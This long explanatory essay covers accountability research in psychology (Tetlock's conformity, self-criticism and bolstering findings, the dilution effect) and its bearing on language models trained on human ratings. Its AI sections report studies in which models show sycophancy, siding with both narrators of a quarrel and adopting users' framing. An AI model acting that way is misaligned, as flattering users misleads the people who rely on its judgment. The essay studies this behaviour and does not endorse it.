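# Accountability and the quality of judgment, in people and in AI systems that can be sanctioned

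## What accountability, stakes and good judgment mean

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to someone who may reward or penalise them. Since the early 1970s, researchers have studied how that expectation changes what people think and what they say. The same question now comes up for AI systems, which many people consult about right and wrong.

Suppose a stranger asks a housing adviser whether a plan for sharing repair costs in a block of flats is fair. She reads it and says no, because the ground-floor tenants would be paying for a lift they never use. A week later, the plan's author, who also decides her pay, asks her the same question about the same plan. She may read it more closely this time, since a careless answer could hurt her. The author's power over her pay may also lead her to see the lift charge as reasonable.

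Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose model has guided most of the research, breaks accountability down into several questions. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) ask who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing. With the stranger, most of these questions have no answer. With the author, the adviser must answer to him for a verdict on fairness, under rules that nobody has spelled out (may she say that she isn't sure?), and with her pay at risk. Changing any of these answers changes the situation. If the tenants set her pay, for example, she would be under the opposite pressure. Tetlock and Mellers add that such variations can alter what people say they think, how they actually think, or both, and that an observer can easily confuse the two.

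*An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) treats accountability as a person's belief that an audience could evaluate her, that she might have to explain herself, and that rewards or sanctions depend on the result. She can feel accountable even if the evaluation never happens and no one intends to cut her pay.

### The parts of accountability

The second conversation differs in four ways. The adviser is identifiable, meaning the author knows who she is. He will form a view of her verdict, he can ask her for reasons, and he can impose a sanction, meaning a penalty on her. In ordinary life these conditions usually occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them affects judgment.

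Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002), in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, separated some of them in four experiments. Undergraduates wrote a one-page opinion essay on whether the United States should explore another planet, and graded their own work. In the simplest version, with 77 students, those who expected to defend their grades in person to a prize-winning graduate student averaged 6.31 on a nine-point scale, while those promised anonymity averaged 6.82.

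The third experiment separated the effect of being named from the effect of having to defend a grade. Of 150 students, a third had to defend the grades they gave themselves under their own names, a third had to defend them in writing but anonymously, and a third were anonymous and did not have to defend them. Their average grades, now on an eleven-point scale, were 7.21, 7.94 and 8.27, and the gap between the two anonymous groups could easily have been due to chance. A fourth experiment varied the reader's reputation. Students who had to defend their grades by name to a harsh, judgmental reader gave themselves an average of 6.37. Those with a relaxed reader gave themselves 7.78, almost exactly what students gave themselves when they answered to nobody.

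Requiring people to give reasons seems to have little effect unless they are named and expect someone to judge them. The evidence on reason-giving alone is shaky, though, because 21 of the 49 students in the anonymous group who answered the check question said that they would not have to justify anything. The experimenters also didn't compare the grades with anyone else's marks, so the students clearly became more modest but may or may not have become more accurate. The reader had no power over the students, so the experiments cover everything in the adviser's situation except the pay.

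Other laboratories have used quite different mixtures, so two experiments on "accountability" can have very little in common. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, note that many experimenters tell participants they will be interviewed about how they reached a decision, while some hold no interview and offer only a cash bonus for the right answer. People may well also react differently to a request ("we ask that you explain") than to a demand ("you will be required to explain").

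### How to tell whether a judgment is good

When the correct answer eventually becomes known, researchers can score judgments directly. Accuracy is the share of answers that turn out right, or the distance between an estimate and the true value. Calibration is how well confidence matches outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if, of all the events to which she gave a 70% chance, about 70% happen. This differs from accuracy. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

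Judgment can also be measured by how well people resist known biases, often without knowing the correct answer. Researchers give two groups the same decision, tell one group something that should make no difference, such as how much unrecoverable money has already been spent, and compare their answers. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountability improved calibration, and others in which it made people more influenced by money already lost. Some researchers also score the reasoning itself. Integrative complexity is a score from 1 to 7 for how many sides of an issue a text recognises and how well it connects them, though a text can score high and still be wrong.

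How to measure good judgment depends partly on what one wants from the judge. Tetlock and Mellers worry that an intelligence agency that scores its analysts on whether the politicians they serve are satisfied will get flattery, and that an agency that scores only accuracy will sometimes reward careless analysts who had a lucky year.

Moral judgment is harder to assess because no later event will reveal whether the repair plan was fair. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, point out that where correctness is undefined, researchers cannot dismiss changes in a verdict as noise around a true answer. They can, however, apply the logic of the bias experiments by changing something that should be morally irrelevant and holding the rest fixed.

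One such change is who tells the story. Much of this work uses a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave 2,939 of these posts to four language models that were current in early 2025. Trivial edits, such as different weather that day, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking the same model again did. Retelling the same events from another point of view, such as the third person, changed 24.3%.

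A sharper version of the test presents the same quarrel from each party's side. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set called ELEPHANT, which contains 1,591 pairs made up of a post whose writer the crowd cleared and a retelling from the other party's point of view. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a judge that clears both narrators has contradicted itself. That follows only if somebody was in the wrong, and the forum has a separate verdict for quarrels in which nobody was. But the assumption is fair here because the pairs start from posts where the crowd blamed the other side.

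The adviser's own case suggests a third swap, in which the story stays the same but the listener changes. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of a post with their replies to its author, and the two differed for every model.

Researchers can also vary who benefits. Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, told online participants that a "decider" would divide a £1 deduction between them and a second worker, who had made about half as many mistakes. The decider either unfairly charged the participant 25p and the better worker 75p, or fairly reversed those amounts. On a seven-point scale of moral character, participants rated the unfair decider who favoured them 4.35 and the fair one who didn't 3.88. After a short lesson about this bias, the ratings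 were 4.06 and 4.32, a difference small enough to be chance. Lu and colleagues count that as eliminating the bias, although an impartial judge would presumably rate the fair decider clearly higher. In later studies, making people justify their ratings did not reduce the bias.

Passing such tests is necessary but not sufficient for good moral judgment. An adviser who always sides with the landlord gives the same verdict no matter who asks, but still judges badly.

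The opposite mistake is to treat every agreeable answer as a fault. If the plan is fair, the adviser who tells its author so has done her job. AI researchers call the fault sycophancy, a system's tendency to favour what the user or evaluator believes or wants over its own best answer. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a reply should count as sycophantic only if the user has given some cue about what they think or want, the reply shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the reply less honest or rigorous, for example by leaving a premise unexamined. Warmth alone doesn't qualify, and neither does changing one's mind on new evidence. The last condition is the hardest to apply to a moral question, and the swaps help with applying it.

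### How ratings shape a language model

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. Yang and colleagues describe a standard training sequence of at least three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to continue an enormous body of ordinary text. Developers then fine-tune it on curated examples of instructions with good responses. Finally, they train it on preferences, which are judgments about which of several answers is better.

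That last stage often uses a reward, which is a number assigned to an answer. People compare pairs of answers, and developers may train a second model to predict those comparisons, since it can rate far more answers than people can. Some methods skip the number and adjust the model's weights directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. OpenAI says that its models write responses to a prompt, the company rates them against its reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. This process favors true answers only to the extent that they receive higher ratings.

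*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) gives a worked example with moral questions. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, drew 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had a small model write eight answers to each prompt. The same model then compared all 28 possible pairs of answers for quality of argument, in both orders, for a total of 56 comparisons. The researchers turned the results into a score for each answer, with a penalty for running longer than the others, and subtracted the average score of the other seven. Training then made answers with a result above zero more likely and those below zero less likely.

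Training made the model more consistent in one respect but did not improve its judgment. On hard dilemmas from a separate test, reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterwards. But when it heard a quarrel from each side, it agreed with both narrators almost as often as before (45.3% before, 44.0% after). On a test of matching fables to their morals, which does have an answer key, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

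De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tried putting four chosen examples in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, without changing the weights. Order reversals then changed only 2.1% of verdicts, and the rate of siding with both narrators fell to 26.8%. But the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, against 5.2% without the examples. A prompt can evidently move a model's judgments as far as training can, but it works only while it is in the model's input, whereas new weights affect every later conversation. The same limit applies to a prompt warning that a bad answer will bring a penalty. The warning may change the answer, but no penalty has to follow, and even if one does, the model's weights stay the same unless somebody retrains it.

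### Three ways to give an AI system a stake

A stake is something that whoever makes a judgment stands to gain or lose by it. An AI system, such as a language model giving advice, has a stake if what later happens to the system depends on what it said. This definition leaves open whether the system feels anything about what happens to it.

A sanction is a penalty that an authority imposes on an AI system after finding fault with it, such as a fine, loss of access to tools or customers, retraining, or replacement by another model. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. It would fall on the developer, the business that deploys the system or, in some proposals, assets that the system itself holds. Someone must first prove harm, which is difficult with moral advice because a wrong opinion about fairness may hurt many people slightly without any of them being able to prove it.

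Evaluator approval consists of the ratings, by people or models, that developers use to train a system or choose between systems. Any answer can be rated, even if it involves no fault or harm. Of the three, evaluator approval is most like an author who sets the adviser's pay. It is already in use, but it cannot be the only source of obliging answers, because Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three openly documented models was present before the preference stage began.

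Accountability, stakes and good judgment are less separate in practice than in theory. A fine or damages award against a company does not affect its model until someone there retrains the model, rewrites its instructions or replaces it. If the company retrains the model on new ratings, the sanction reaches it as another round of evaluator approval, and its effect depends heavily on who gives the ratings and what they can check.

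The evidence from people leaves open whether stakes like these would make an AI system's moral judgment more careful or more obliging. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews evidence on when accountability weakens a bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. People under pressure to justify themselves may criticise their own reasoning in advance, adopt the audience's view, or defend what they have already said more firmly. A careful adviser would notice the lift clause whoever was asking, while an obliging one would notice it for the tenants and miss it for the author. Someone who saw only one of those meetings could easily think the obliging adviser was careful.

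## Conformity, self-criticism and defence of past positions

According to Tetlock, whether someone in the adviser's position becomes careful or obliging depends mainly on whether she knows what her audience thinks and whether she has already taken a position. He called this the social contingency model because, in it, how people think depends on their social situation.

Tetlock wanted his model to reconcile findings that seemed to conflict. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) includes several of them. Negotiators who had to justify a deal to the people they represented found it harder to compromise, probably because they wanted to look tough. In other experiments, people who expected to justify their views paid more attention to evidence against their first impressions. Decision-makers with insecure jobs and a sceptical board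 stuck with failing policies.

### Three responses to an audience

Tetlock assumes that people want the approval and respect of those they answer to, and that they prefer not to think harder than they have to. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the 1985 essay that set out his approach, he wanted psychologists to see the decision-maker as a politician with constituents to satisfy. He offered this as a complement to the usual picture of a lone individual processing information.

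Suppose the adviser knows that the author likes his repair plan, and she hasn't yet given an opinion. The easiest thing for her to do is agree with him, because she then avoids both an argument and the work of weighing up the plan. Tetlock calls this mental shortcut the acceptability heuristic.

Now suppose she can't tell whether the author wants to keep the plan or drop it. She has no known view to agree with, so she has to prepare for objections from either side, which is called preemptive self-criticism. She notices the lift charge, then asks herself what the upstairs tenants would say if the ground floor paid nothing.

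If she told the author last week that the plan was fair, reversing herself would make her look careless or weak, so she spends most of her effort finding reasons why she was right, which is called defensive bolstering.

People can also combine these responses. Those who don't know their audience's view may guess it, shift towards the guess and still look for objections. Those who do know it may consider it seriously enough to adopt it in private.

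Tetlock published two experiments in 1983 that supported parts of this account. In one, as Psych Safety summarises it, people who expected to explain themselves to someone with known liberal or conservative views moved their stated positions towards that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. Those who didn't know the other person's views kept their positions, but they thought in more complex ways and seemed to anticipate counterarguments.

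In the other experiment, participants considered the evidence in a murder trial, a task in which people tend to give too much weight to whatever they read first. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, report that accountability eliminated this bias and improved people's memory of the evidence. But it reduced the bias only if participants learned that they were accountable before they saw the evidence. Those who found out afterwards had presumably formed their impressions already, and expecting an interview couldn't change how carefully they had read.

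Tetlock saw a possible use for this in organisations. According to Psych Safety, he thought "multiple advocacy", an arrangement proposed by Alexander George, was particularly worth investigating. Advocates from different parts of an organisation hold a structured, balanced debate while the leaders keep their own views to themselves. In the adviser's office, the author would have to let her debate the plan with someone who disagreed before revealing that he liked it.

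### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested all three responses in one experiment with 325 participants. They asked about affirmative action quotas, charging tuition at the University of California, a freeze on new American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and capital punishment.

Some participants were accountable to nobody. The experimenter promised them anonymity and said that researchers at another institution would analyse their answers. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them knew nothing about their partner's views, some learned that the partner was consistently liberal, and some learned that the partner was consistently conservative.

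The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Half the groups spent five minutes listing their thoughts before rating the policies, and the other half rated the policies first. The rating scales ran from unfair to fair, foolish to wise and bad to good, so participants were giving something close to a moral verdict. Everyone who expected a conversation knew about it before starting either task.

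Trained coders then scored the listed thoughts for integrative complexity, which combines differentiation (recognising several sides) and integration (connecting them). One participant, who wrote that capital punishment is barbaric and that a civilised society doesn't kill to avenge crimes, scored 1. Another felt torn between crimes that seem to call for death and the danger of executing an innocent person, and scored 3 for seeing two considerations without relating them. A third, who compared the viewpoints of victims and criminals and ended up supporting execution only where guilt was beyond doubt and the crime was especially vicious, scored 5. A score of 7 requires an account of how several values trade off against one another, and nobody achieved it. The score doesn't depend on the position taken, so thoughtful opponents and supporters of the death penalty can score the same.

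These are the average scores for each group. Both measures run from 1 to 7, and a higher attitude score means a more liberal opinion.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, attitudes first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, attitudes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
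| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

When people listed their thoughts first, an unknown audience raised complexity from 1.56 to 2.05, while known audiences made much less difference. On average, there was little sign that these participants with an unknown audience retreated to the middle of the rating scale to avoid a quarrel, as the researchers had worried they might. Their attitudes averaged 4.68, close to the 4.80 of people with no audience, on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

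People who knew their partner's views shifted their own towards them, by 0.69 points when the partner was liberal and 0.43 when the partner was conservative. Most participants already leaned liberal, and the researchers think this made them less willing to move to the right.

When people gave their ratings first, accountability instead lowered complexity, from 1.64 with no audience to between 1.32 and 1.47. The largest contrast is between the two groups with an unknown partner, who scored 2.05 if they thought before rating and 1.39 if they rated before thinking. Both groups had heard about the conversation before they stated any opinion, so early notice of accountability isn't enough. People also need a chance to think before they commit to a view. If the adviser has to tick "fair" or "unfair" at the top of a form and give her reasons underneath, she will probably use the space to defend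 the answer she ticked.

Anonymous participants showed no sign of this simplification. They scored 1.64 after rating the policies and 1.56 before, a difference small enough to be chance. Tetlock and his co-authors had expected some simplification even without an audience, since people like to feel that their choices were right. Commitment seems to have narrowed people's thinking only when they also had an audience.

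The anonymous group was somewhat affected by its own ratings, though. Those who had already rated the policies listed an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue, compared with 1.75 among those who hadn't, but about the same number of conservative thoughts (0.71 compared with 0.78). In a mostly liberal group, that looks like people finding extra support for their own side while still admitting the objections.

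Personality mostly made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to. Dogmatic people wrote somewhat simpler thoughts overall but were no more prone to bolstering than anyone else, and socially anxious people were no more likely to shift towards their partner. Accountable participants, who faced nothing worse than an awkward conversation, reported being more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale) and also having more fun (3.93 against 3.15).

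### Whether conformity changes thought or only speech

In an experiment by Tetlock and his co-authors, participants moved towards a partner's known views only if they wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies. Those who rated the policies first hardly moved, averaging 4.71 with a liberal partner and 4.67 with a conservative one, against 4.64 with no partner. The researchers had predicted conformity in either order, because if agreeing with the audience is a mental shortcut, people should be able to do it without stopping to think.

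Their thoughts had changed as well. People with no audience listed 1.75 liberal and 0.78 conservative thoughts per issue. Those expecting a liberal partner listed 2.00 and 0.49, and those expecting a conservative partner listed 1.49 and 0.93. The partner was due to see the ratings, but the experimenter had told everyone that the thought lists were confidential, and participants put only a code number on them. Someone who merely wanted to be polite could therefore have adjusted the ratings without changing the list.

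When the researchers adjusted the attitude scores for the number of liberal and conservative thoughts each person had listed, the effect of the audience shrank substantially but did not disappear. They concluded that participants had tried to see the issues as their partner would, and had adopted some of that perspective. If so, much of the conformity came from participants persuading themselves before their partner had said anything.

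This is plausible, but the statistical adjustment can't establish which came first. A participant who had already decided to please a conservative partner would have good reason to think of conservative arguments, since they would soon have to keep up that position in conversation. The list would then be a result of the decision to conform. The random assignment of the order is better evidence, because it shows that the opportunity to think made a difference, but participants may have used that opportunity to work out how to get on with a stranger.

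In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that people sometimes drift towards the prevailing view without noticing and sometimes move deliberately. He described "elastic-band shifts", in which people adopt the audience's position and return to their own when the audience disappears. Participants in the 1989 experiment rated each policy only once, so we don't know how many would have moved back. One way to find out would be to ask people again once the audience has gone.

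The difference matters to anyone who relies on the adviser. If she only pretends to agree with the author's plan, she still has her own opinion and may share it with a tenant who asks in confidence. If she has talked herself into the plan, she will give the same answer in private as in public. She will also defend the plan more convincingly, because she believes in it.

People may also persuade themselves by speaking. In what psychologists call "saying is believing", speakers adapt a message to their listeners and then come to believe their own version. *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* (2021) tested whether speakers adapt the message, using about fifty participants who described a laptop to a group whose opinion of it they knew. The group's opinion had no significant effect on the descriptions by itself. It mattered only in combination with how unified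 the group seemed and how far the speaker trusted it as a source of knowledge. A three-way pattern in such a small sample is weak evidence. If the pattern holds up, some conformity may be reasonable deference to people who might know better. That defence would hardly apply to the participants in 1989, whose partner was just another participant with strong opinions.

A similar doubt applies to self-criticism, because people who face an unknown audience might hedge what they say without thinking any harder. Tetlock and Boettger tested this by asking students to predict a stranger's grades from facts such as how many hours he studied. If accountable students had only been hedging, they would have moved every prediction towards the middle, whatever they had read. Instead, they responded more strongly than other students to further relevant evidence. They also gave more weight to irrelevant details,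 an error called the dilution effect. Both results suggest that accountability changed how students used the information, not just how boldly they spoke.

### Advertising professionals

The participants in these experiments had no boss to consider, and the conversation could not affect their careers. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied people who had both concerns, employees in the account service, research and creative departments of several advertising agencies. The experiment simulated a meeting about advertising copy. Participants first judged 12 advertisements privately, then saw research data and predicted numerically how much consumers would like each one. Brown varied whether they expected to be accountable for their predictions and how informative the research was, and estimated how much weight each person gave to the research and to their own earlier judgment.

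Accountability made account and research staff rely on the research more and creative staff rely on it less. Brown attributes this to the different audiences the groups had in mind. Supervisors in account service and research tend to like numbers and analysis, while those in creative departments tend to value empathy and personal judgment. Brown calls the result "policy bolstering", meaning that people favour the way of deciding that their constituency prefers.

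Conformity to departmental habits is a better explanation than defence of a past position for how accountability changed the staff's behaviour. The creative, account and research staff had all judged the advertisements privately before they saw the research. The creative staff could therefore have been defending their first judgments, but accountability moved the account and research staff away from theirs.

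This extends Tetlock's model. His participants adopted their partner's conclusions, while Brown's professionals seem to have adopted their audience's method. That kind of conformity would be much harder for an outsider to notice, because someone who cites consumer research at every step looks rigorous, even though she may be doing it mainly because her boss likes data. An audience can also influence a judgment this way without having any opinion on the case. Even if the repair plan's author has no view about the lift, the adviser can please him by counting who uses what if she knows that he always settles disputes that way.

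Accountability also had some good effects. The accountable professionals paid close attention to the research, and when it was uninformative they rightly relied more on their own judgment. But accountability made people more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate, which is a problem in any meeting where the most confident person tends to win. Brown adds that accountability may make it harder for people from different departments to agree, since each returns to their own department's standards.

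### How much the complexity score can tell

The 1989 results fit the model well, but the differences were small. An unknown audience raised the average score by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 7, to only 2.05. A score of 2 marks the transition between seeing one side and clearly recognising another, so most of the thoughts in the "self-critical" group were still fairly one-sided, with an occasional qualification. Only one of the two coders was unaware of the hypotheses, although the researchers used that coder's score wherever the two disagreed.

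The complexity score also depends on which views are common in the group. In this mostly liberal group, people who listed more conservative thoughts tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.34), while the number of liberal thoughts was almost unrelated to the score (0.07). Conservative thoughts usually qualified a liberal argument, and qualifications raise the score. In a mostly conservative group, liberal thoughts would probably have had that effect.

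In an example from *Finding uncommon ground* (2021), a study of extremist online forums, the statement that a car is black scores 1 on the scale, and adding that it has a white stripe raises the score to 3. If the car has no stripe, the simpler statement is the right one. In *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, Baron (2018) compares the score with his own idea of actively open-minded thinking, which concerns whether people look fairly at both sides and hold their conclusions with suitable confidence. He regards differentiation as essentially the same as fairness in this sense, but he doesn't assume that more thinking is always better.

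People's scores on tests of moral reasoning may also depend on how they want to be seen. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning in six stages, from fear of punishment up to universal principles of justice. *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgment* (Kunka, 1985) reviews studies in which conservatives tended to reason at the fourth stage, where people consider the good of society as a whole, and liberals tended to reason above it. Critics argued that Kohlberg had mistaken his own liberal values for maturity, and that adults' answers partly express the political identity they want to present. If the critics are right, a person could score higher by working out what the examiner admires.

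The best evidence that complex thinking can improve judgment comes from Tetlock and Kim (1987), *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, where predictions could be checked against real answers. Participants read real people's answers to 16 items from a personality questionnaire and predicted their answers to other items. Participants who learned before reading that they would have to justify themselves formed more complex impressions, predicted more accurately and had more realistic confidence. According to Tetlock and Boettger, the added complexity accounted for both the greater accuracy and the more realistic confidence.

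Nobody can score an opinion on capital punishment that way, or a decision about how severely to punish someone. Pennington and Schlenker (1999), in *Accountability for consequential decisions*, led college students to believe that they were judging a real cheating case for a student honour court. The students recommended harsher punishment when they expected to have to explain their decisions. They may have read the case more closely and found it more serious, or they may equally have guessed that people who care about an honour court would want cheats punished harshly.

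## Why an unknown audience is not enough

Not knowing what the audience thinks is only one of the conditions that Tetlock and Jennifer Lerner listed for accountability to improve judgment, and people can judge worse even when nearly all of those conditions hold. People often mention only this condition when they sum up the research, and Tetlock's own label for the helpful kind of accountability, "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience", can give the impression that it is enough. He used the label in an interview with the journalist Beck (2017), *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, where he also said that most forms of accountability do not benefit judgment.

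### The full list of conditions

In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learn, before forming any opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also want accuracy, care about how people reach their judgment rather than about getting a specific result, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

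Lerner and Tetlock recommend treating thought as an internal dialogue, which helps explain why so many details of the audience matter. Before the housing adviser meets the plan's author, she rehearses what she will say and how he might answer. She will probably question her own reasoning about as hard as she imagines he will.

Early notice guards against defensive bolstering, and not knowing the audience's view guards against conformity. But if the author keeps his opinion to himself and mainly wants the meeting over by noon, she still has no reason to look for objections, because he won't raise any. The audience therefore has to want accuracy. It also has to care about her reasoning and not just a specific result. If the author only wants to get the plan through a tenants' vote, she will think about votes and may never reach the lift charge.

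The adviser needs only a plausible argument to persuade someone who has never read a repair bill. If her listener knows the building well, she has to expect him to ask about the ground floor.

Legitimacy matters because people resent some questioners. According to a passage Beck quotes from the review, people who sense that an illegitimate audience wants to influence their beliefs may assert their own views more vigorously or stop engaging with the task. Tetlock said in the interview that people need to believe they will answer to an audience they respect. The adviser would probably not examine her own reasoning for the author's brother-in-law, because he has no connection with the building.

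An audience's views also rarely stay unknown for long. Sedikides and colleagues cite evidence that people shift towards an audience's views even when they can only guess them, and that people overestimate how far others share their own opinions. The adviser may hear nothing from the plan's author and still assume that he likes his own plan. Elected politicians pay to find out what their audience thinks, and Tetlock pointed out to Beck that they routinely spend a lot of time with pollsters.

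### Four biases that accountability reduced

The best support for the list comes from experiments in which accountability weakened a known bias. In Tetlock's 1983 murder-trial experiment, 72 participants acted as jurors and read evidence for and against a suspect in different orders. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (Schillemans, 2022) reports that they then thought about the case for two minutes before they had to recall the evidence. First impressions did not dominate when participants learned early that they would be held accountable.

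People who read an essay tend to believe that its writer holds the opinions in it, even when they know the writer was assigned that side. In a 1985 experiment, Tetlock found that accountable readers showed less of this bias, called over-attribution. The third bias was overconfidence, which accountability reduced in Tetlock and Kim's questionnaire experiment.

The fourth bias was self-enhancement, tested in the experiments where students graded their own essays. Sedikides and colleagues started with three rival predictions. Accountability might have no effect, because the reader had no power over the students and no known opinion of their work. It might raise the grades, because students who thought well of their essays would assume that the reader did too. Or it might lower them, because students would look for faults before the reader could. The grades fell. In the last experiment, the researchers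 traced the fall to students expecting an evaluation and focusing on their own weaknesses, which closely resembles what Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism.

In all four cases, people had the information they needed but neglected it, so anything that made them look again would have helped. The jurors paid too little attention to the later evidence, and the readers ignored that the writer had no choice. People predicting questionnaire answers overlooked the ones that didn't fit their picture of the person, and the students overlooked the flaws in their own essays.

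Tetlock and Boettger noticed that earlier experiments on reducing bias had all used tasks where more complex thinking was likely to help, so they designed an experiment where it was likely to do harm.

### What irrelevant facts did to accountable people

Their 1989 experiment concerned the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens people's response to relevant information. Earlier researchers had found that people make strong predictions about a student's grades if they know only how many hours he studies, and much milder ones if they also learn, say, how many plants he keeps.

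Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some learned only that. Others also learned that his friends considered him honest, that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, that he called himself cheerful and that he had never dated one person for more than two months. The rest learned extra facts that were relevant to his grades. For half of them, these facts supported what his study hours suggested (a hard-working Robert found most of his courses extremely interesting), and for the other half they contradicted it (a hard-working Robert found most of his courses boring).

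Before seeing any evidence, half the participants were told that researchers would interview them on tape about the kinds of information people use to form impressions of others. The others were told that nobody, including the experimenter, would know how they had answered. The instructions allowed everyone to ignore the facts and predict 3.0, about the average at Berkeley, if they found nothing useful in them.

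The same participants judged how likely it was that David, a psychotherapy patient, abused children. Some learned that he had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, and others that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. The irrelevant facts included his IQ of 110 and a back injury from skiing.

The table shows how far the average prediction was from the neutral answer, which was 3.0 for grades and 6 on an 11-point scale for child abuse. A larger number means a bolder prediction in either direction.

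| Facts provided | Grades, not accountable | Grades, accountable | Abuse, not accountable | Abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic relevant facts only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant facts added | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With contradictory facts added | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| With supporting facts added | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant facts reduced the boldness of grade predictions by 0.26 among people who were not accountable and by 0.51 among those who were. Accountable participants who knew about Robert's tennis and love life predicted a nearly average grade, whether he studied 3 hours a week or 31. Their predictions ended up almost as close to the middle as those of accountable people who had real contradictory evidence (0.11 against 0.08). The judgments about David followed the same pattern, except that contradictory evidence left both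 groups so close to the neutral answer that accountability could make little difference.

To make sure the irrelevant facts were irrelevant, the experimenters kept only those that at least 80% of a separate group of students rated as having no predictive value. They also confirmed that the facts didn't seem informative in combination, and that people didn't take them as signs of an average student, which would have justified a prediction near 3.0.

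Hedging can't explain the result, because accountable people made bolder predictions than the others when the extra facts supported the first facts. The difference was clear in David's case (3.65 against 2.65).

### Why more thought made the judgment worse

The participants had written down their impressions before predicting, so Tetlock and Boettger could see how the accountable ones had used the trivia. One decided that Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another took his cheerfulness for superficiality. A third reasoned that a man who sometimes plays sports must have plenty of energy, which would help him study. These inferences could be right, but they are weak grounds for predicting his grades.

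The scores for integrative complexity fit this explanation. When people had irrelevant facts, accountability raised the average score for their impressions of Robert from 1.50 to 2.10. When they knew only his study hours, accountability made no difference (1.40 without it and 1.35 with it), presumably because there was nothing to connect. Among people who had read the irrelevant facts, those who wrote more complex impressions tended to make milder predictions, with a correlation of -0.46 in both tasks. Adjusting for complexity reduced the extra dilution among accountable people but left a substantial amount, so complex thinking is probably only part of the cause.

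Accountability made people use more of the information they were given, but it did not make them better at telling which information mattered. This helped when they had been neglecting good evidence, but they also used extra information that was worthless. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) describe a similar result from another laboratory, where people who had to justify how they reached a judgment often considered more of the relevant cues but were also more likely to consider irrelevant ones.

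A badly chosen audience probably doesn't explain the outcome, because the 1989 experiment met nearly all of the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock later listed. Participants heard about the interview before they saw any evidence, and they didn't know the interviewers' views. The interviewers were researchers who presumably knew the subject, had an obvious reason to ask and were interested in how people formed their impressions. It is less clear whether the interviewers cared about accuracy, though they did ask for participants' best guesses.

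Tetlock and Boettger were unsure that dilution is always a mistake. People normally mention only what is relevant, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, so a participant could reasonably assume that the experimenter had included Robert's tennis for a reason. A participant who expects to discuss the case with a researcher has even more reason to think so, because the researcher may ask her about the tennis. Tetlock and Boettger expected the effect to disappear if the added facts were absurd enough, such as methane storms on Jupiter.

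It is also unclear whether the diluted predictions were worse, because Robert was invented and had no real grades to compare them with. If people who knew only his study hours made predictions that were too extreme, those distracted by trivia might have been more accurate by luck. The experiment does show that accountable people gave the same relevant fact much less weight when it came with facts they had good reason to ignore.

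The problem could easily be worse in moral judgment, where people also disagree about what is relevant. The adviser might learn that the plan's author was recently widowed and runs the building's garden club. Neither fact changes what the ground-floor tenants would pay for the lift. But an adviser who expects to justify her verdict may still try to take account of everything in the file, and end up calling the charge "understandable in the circumstances", which would probably look like a balanced opinion to a reader.

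### When change creates victims

In 1994, Tetlock and Boettger found that when a change would create victims, accountability also strengthens the status quo effect, people's tendency to prefer whatever arrangement already exists. Tetlock and Mellers include this among the perverse effects of accountability, as a form of risk aversion.

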